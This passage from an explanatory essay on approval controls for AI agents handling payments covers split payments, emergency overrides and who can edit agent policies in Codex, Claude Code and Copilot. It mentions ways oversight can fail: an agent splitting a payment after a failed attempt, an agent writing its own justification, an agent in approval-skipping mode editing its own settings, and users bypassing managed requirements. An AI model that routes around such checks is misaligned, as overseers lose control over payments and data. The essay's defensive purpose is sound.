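Software can detect this as soon as Ben makes the request, by checking whether anyone could complete the later steps. With *n* people and *k* steps, there are at most *nᵏ* ways to assign people to steps, which is 27 here and 810,000 for 30 people and four steps. No known method is fast for every set of rules, but few approvals have enough steps for that to matter. The operator should also run the check with each person removed in turn, to see what happens when someone is ill. If the company's outside accountant could act as both a security reviewer and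 a finance approver, the company could pay its supplier with any one of Ana, Ben, Carla and the accountant away.

Sandhu offers another solution for when a supervisor has prepared a voucher and no other supervisor is free to approve it. A clerk can take over responsibility for preparing the voucher, which allows the supervisor to approve it. The supervisor may void the voucher and let the clerk start again, have the clerk redo only the last step, or replace their own name with the clerk's.

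Replacing the name on an instruction would be risky for an agent's payments. If Ben wrote the instruction and Ana only puts her name on it, Ben still controls both the request and the approval. Ana should read the invoice and give the agent a new instruction herself, and she should be free to decline.

Companies can also separate duties too much. Sandhu notes that an account may receive hundreds of debits and credits while the organisation has only a few dozen clerks, so requiring a different person for every entry would paralyse it. His rule applies only to the steps of one cheque. The accounts department could likewise let the same finance approver handle many payments to a supplier, as long as they didn't request any of them.

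### Dividing a large action into small ones

A dishonest employee can get round rule 3 by making the sham supplier "known". The first invoice is for 1,500 euros and the parts arrive, so the finance approver releases the payment. The employee can then take 48,000 euros in 24 payments of 2,000, approving each one alone. An honest employee's agent may also split a payment if its first attempt fails and it looks for another way to finish the task.

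The usual defence is to limit the total as well as each payment. The company might send a payment to a finance approver whenever it would bring the supplier's total for the past 30 days above 5,000 euros. The software has to include held payments in that total. Otherwise the employee could submit all 24 at once, and the software would check each as if it were the first.

Even under this limit, one employee could approve about 60,000 euros a year in payments to the sham supplier, which is more than the original fraud. An employee with three such suppliers could take three times as much. The company also needs a limit on the total each employee can approve, and someone in finance should read a list of the small payments every month. A lower limit would reduce the possible loss but send more routine payments to the finance approvers.

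Financial harm is easier to add up than other kinds. An agent that exports one customer record at a time may never trigger a rule about bulk exports, so the operator has to count records over a period. AWS suggests considering how often requests arrive, the time of day, where they come from and any recent anomalies. These signals could flag 24 payments made in one afternoon, but not 24 payments made a fortnight apart.

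### Emergency overrides that become routine

The policy lets a finance director release a payment alone because the company may not want to wait for the usual approvers when, for example, the production line has stopped and a new supplier will deliver parts only after payment. But if normal approval takes two days and the director answers in two minutes, employees will soon describe routine payments as urgent. In a month with 40 payments to new suppliers, two overrides would leave rule 3 working nearly all the time, but 16 would mean that 40% of those payments went out without a finance approver's check.

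OpenPort allows a more limited exception, in which an administrator temporarily lets an agent carry out certain actions without review. Zhu and colleagues require the software to check that the exception hasn't expired and covers the tool in question. For high-risk actions, the request must also include a written justification. The software checks only that the justification isn't empty, so the word "urgent" would be enough. The agent could also write it, since it arrives with the agent's request.

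Approvals that cover a whole pattern of future actions can do similar damage. AWS recommends limiting each one to a specific command, resource or set of values, and advises against ever approving all future operations of one type. The riskiest actions should either be ineligible for such approvals or need regular reconfirmation.

Operators can also remove an approval for convenience, even when it was originally required for a good security reason. When Copilot changes a project, GitHub doesn't run the project's automated tasks until a person approves them, because those tasks may have access to secrets. GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) introduced a setting that lets administrators remove this step, because waiting for a person slows down testing. This may be sensible for a project with no secrets, but if an administrator turns the setting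 on to meet a deadline, it stays on after the deadline has passed.

A company can keep overrides rare by making each one expire after a single payment and having someone other than the director review it the next working day. It can also set a limit, say three a month, and find out why normal approval is too slow whenever overrides exceed it. Refusing overrides could push employees to pay suppliers outside the agent, so hiring or training another finance approver may be a better solution.

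### One-person firms

In a one-person firm, the owner is the user, the finance approver and the administrator. The malicious user is largely not a concern, because the owner is spending their own money, but the other three cases remain.

The best replacement for a finance approver is someone outside the firm, such as an accountant who agrees to review first payments to new suppliers. If the owner doesn't want to pay for that, the software can hold these payments overnight and request approval again in the morning, on a different device. The delay gives the owner time to notice a payment they didn't request, or to look up a supplier after the salesperson has stopped calling. But nobody else reviews the payment, so an owner who still believes a fraudster's story will approve it again.

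The owner can treat changes to the rules the same way. If a higher spending limit takes effect only after 24 hours, and the software immediately sends an alert to the owner's phone, a thief can't raise the limit and empty the account in one session.

A developer working alone on GitHub has a comparable problem. If the project requires an approval, the developer can't approve a change they asked Copilot to write, and there is nobody else to ask. They can drop the requirement, or let Copilot's approval count if GitHub allows that for changes Copilot wrote. Copilot's review might catch some errors, but it would be reviewing its own work.

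### Who can edit the rules

An employee who can raise the limit in rule 2 to 50,000 euros doesn't need to deceive a finance approver. The company therefore has to check where its software keeps the rules and who can change them.

Codex distinguishes between requirements, which users can't override, and managed defaults, which they can change during a session. An approval setting therefore binds users only if the administrator makes it a requirement. Codex can download requirements from OpenAI's servers, but if the download fails and it has no valid saved copy, it starts without them. A user who could delete the saved copy and block the connection might avoid the requirements this way. The administrator can also install them in a system file on each computer, which prevents this unless employees can edit the file.

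Claude Code can receive managed settings from several sources. By default, it applies the highest-ranked source that contains any policy and ignores most settings in the others without warning. Suppose a company lists forbidden files in a settings file on every computer, and later uses Anthropic's online console to choose which model its developers use. The console ranks higher, so the list of forbidden files would normally stop working. Administrators can avoid this by setting Claude Code to merge the sources, and they can check which ones it has used with a status command. The lowest-ranked source is a part of the Windows registry that users can edit, so a determined employee could change any policy set there.

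If a company builds its finance approval as a hook and delivers it from Anthropic's servers, the developer has to accept the new hook before it applies to an interactive session. This is reasonable because a hook runs commands on the developer's computer, but an employee could delay a control meant to stop them from making the decision themselves.

Agents can edit rules too. Claude Code has a mode that skips approval requests, which lets it write to protected folders, including the one that holds its project settings. Anthropic recommends this mode only in isolated environments where the agent can't do damage, and administrators can disable it. On GitHub, administrators who let Copilot approve changes can exclude the files that define a project's automated tasks from what it may approve. GitHub already tells people to be especially alert to changes in those files.

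When an approver class includes a program, whoever writes the program influences the approvals. Sandhu considered an automated approval step that checks whether a vendor has delivered. He argued that the company should keep separate programs for preparing, approving and issuing a cheque, and that no programmer should be able to modify all three. For the accounts agent, the person who maintains the payment tool shouldn't also maintain the automated check on its payments.

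Rule 5 goes further and requires two administrators, but the products' own settings pages may not enforce this. In Codex, new requirements apply as soon as an administrator saves them. Anthropic tells people who lack access to Claude Code's online console to contact an owner of the company's account, who can make the change. A company could instead keep its rules in a GitHub project that requires two approvals and install them on employees' computers only from there.

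Somebody would still control that project's settings. Zhu and colleagues say that OpenPort can't guarantee safety against a malicious administrator who runs both the software and its approval system. They recommend sending the log to separate storage that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. If the company's auditor controls that storage, an administrator may still be able to weaken a rule but can't erase the evidence afterwards.
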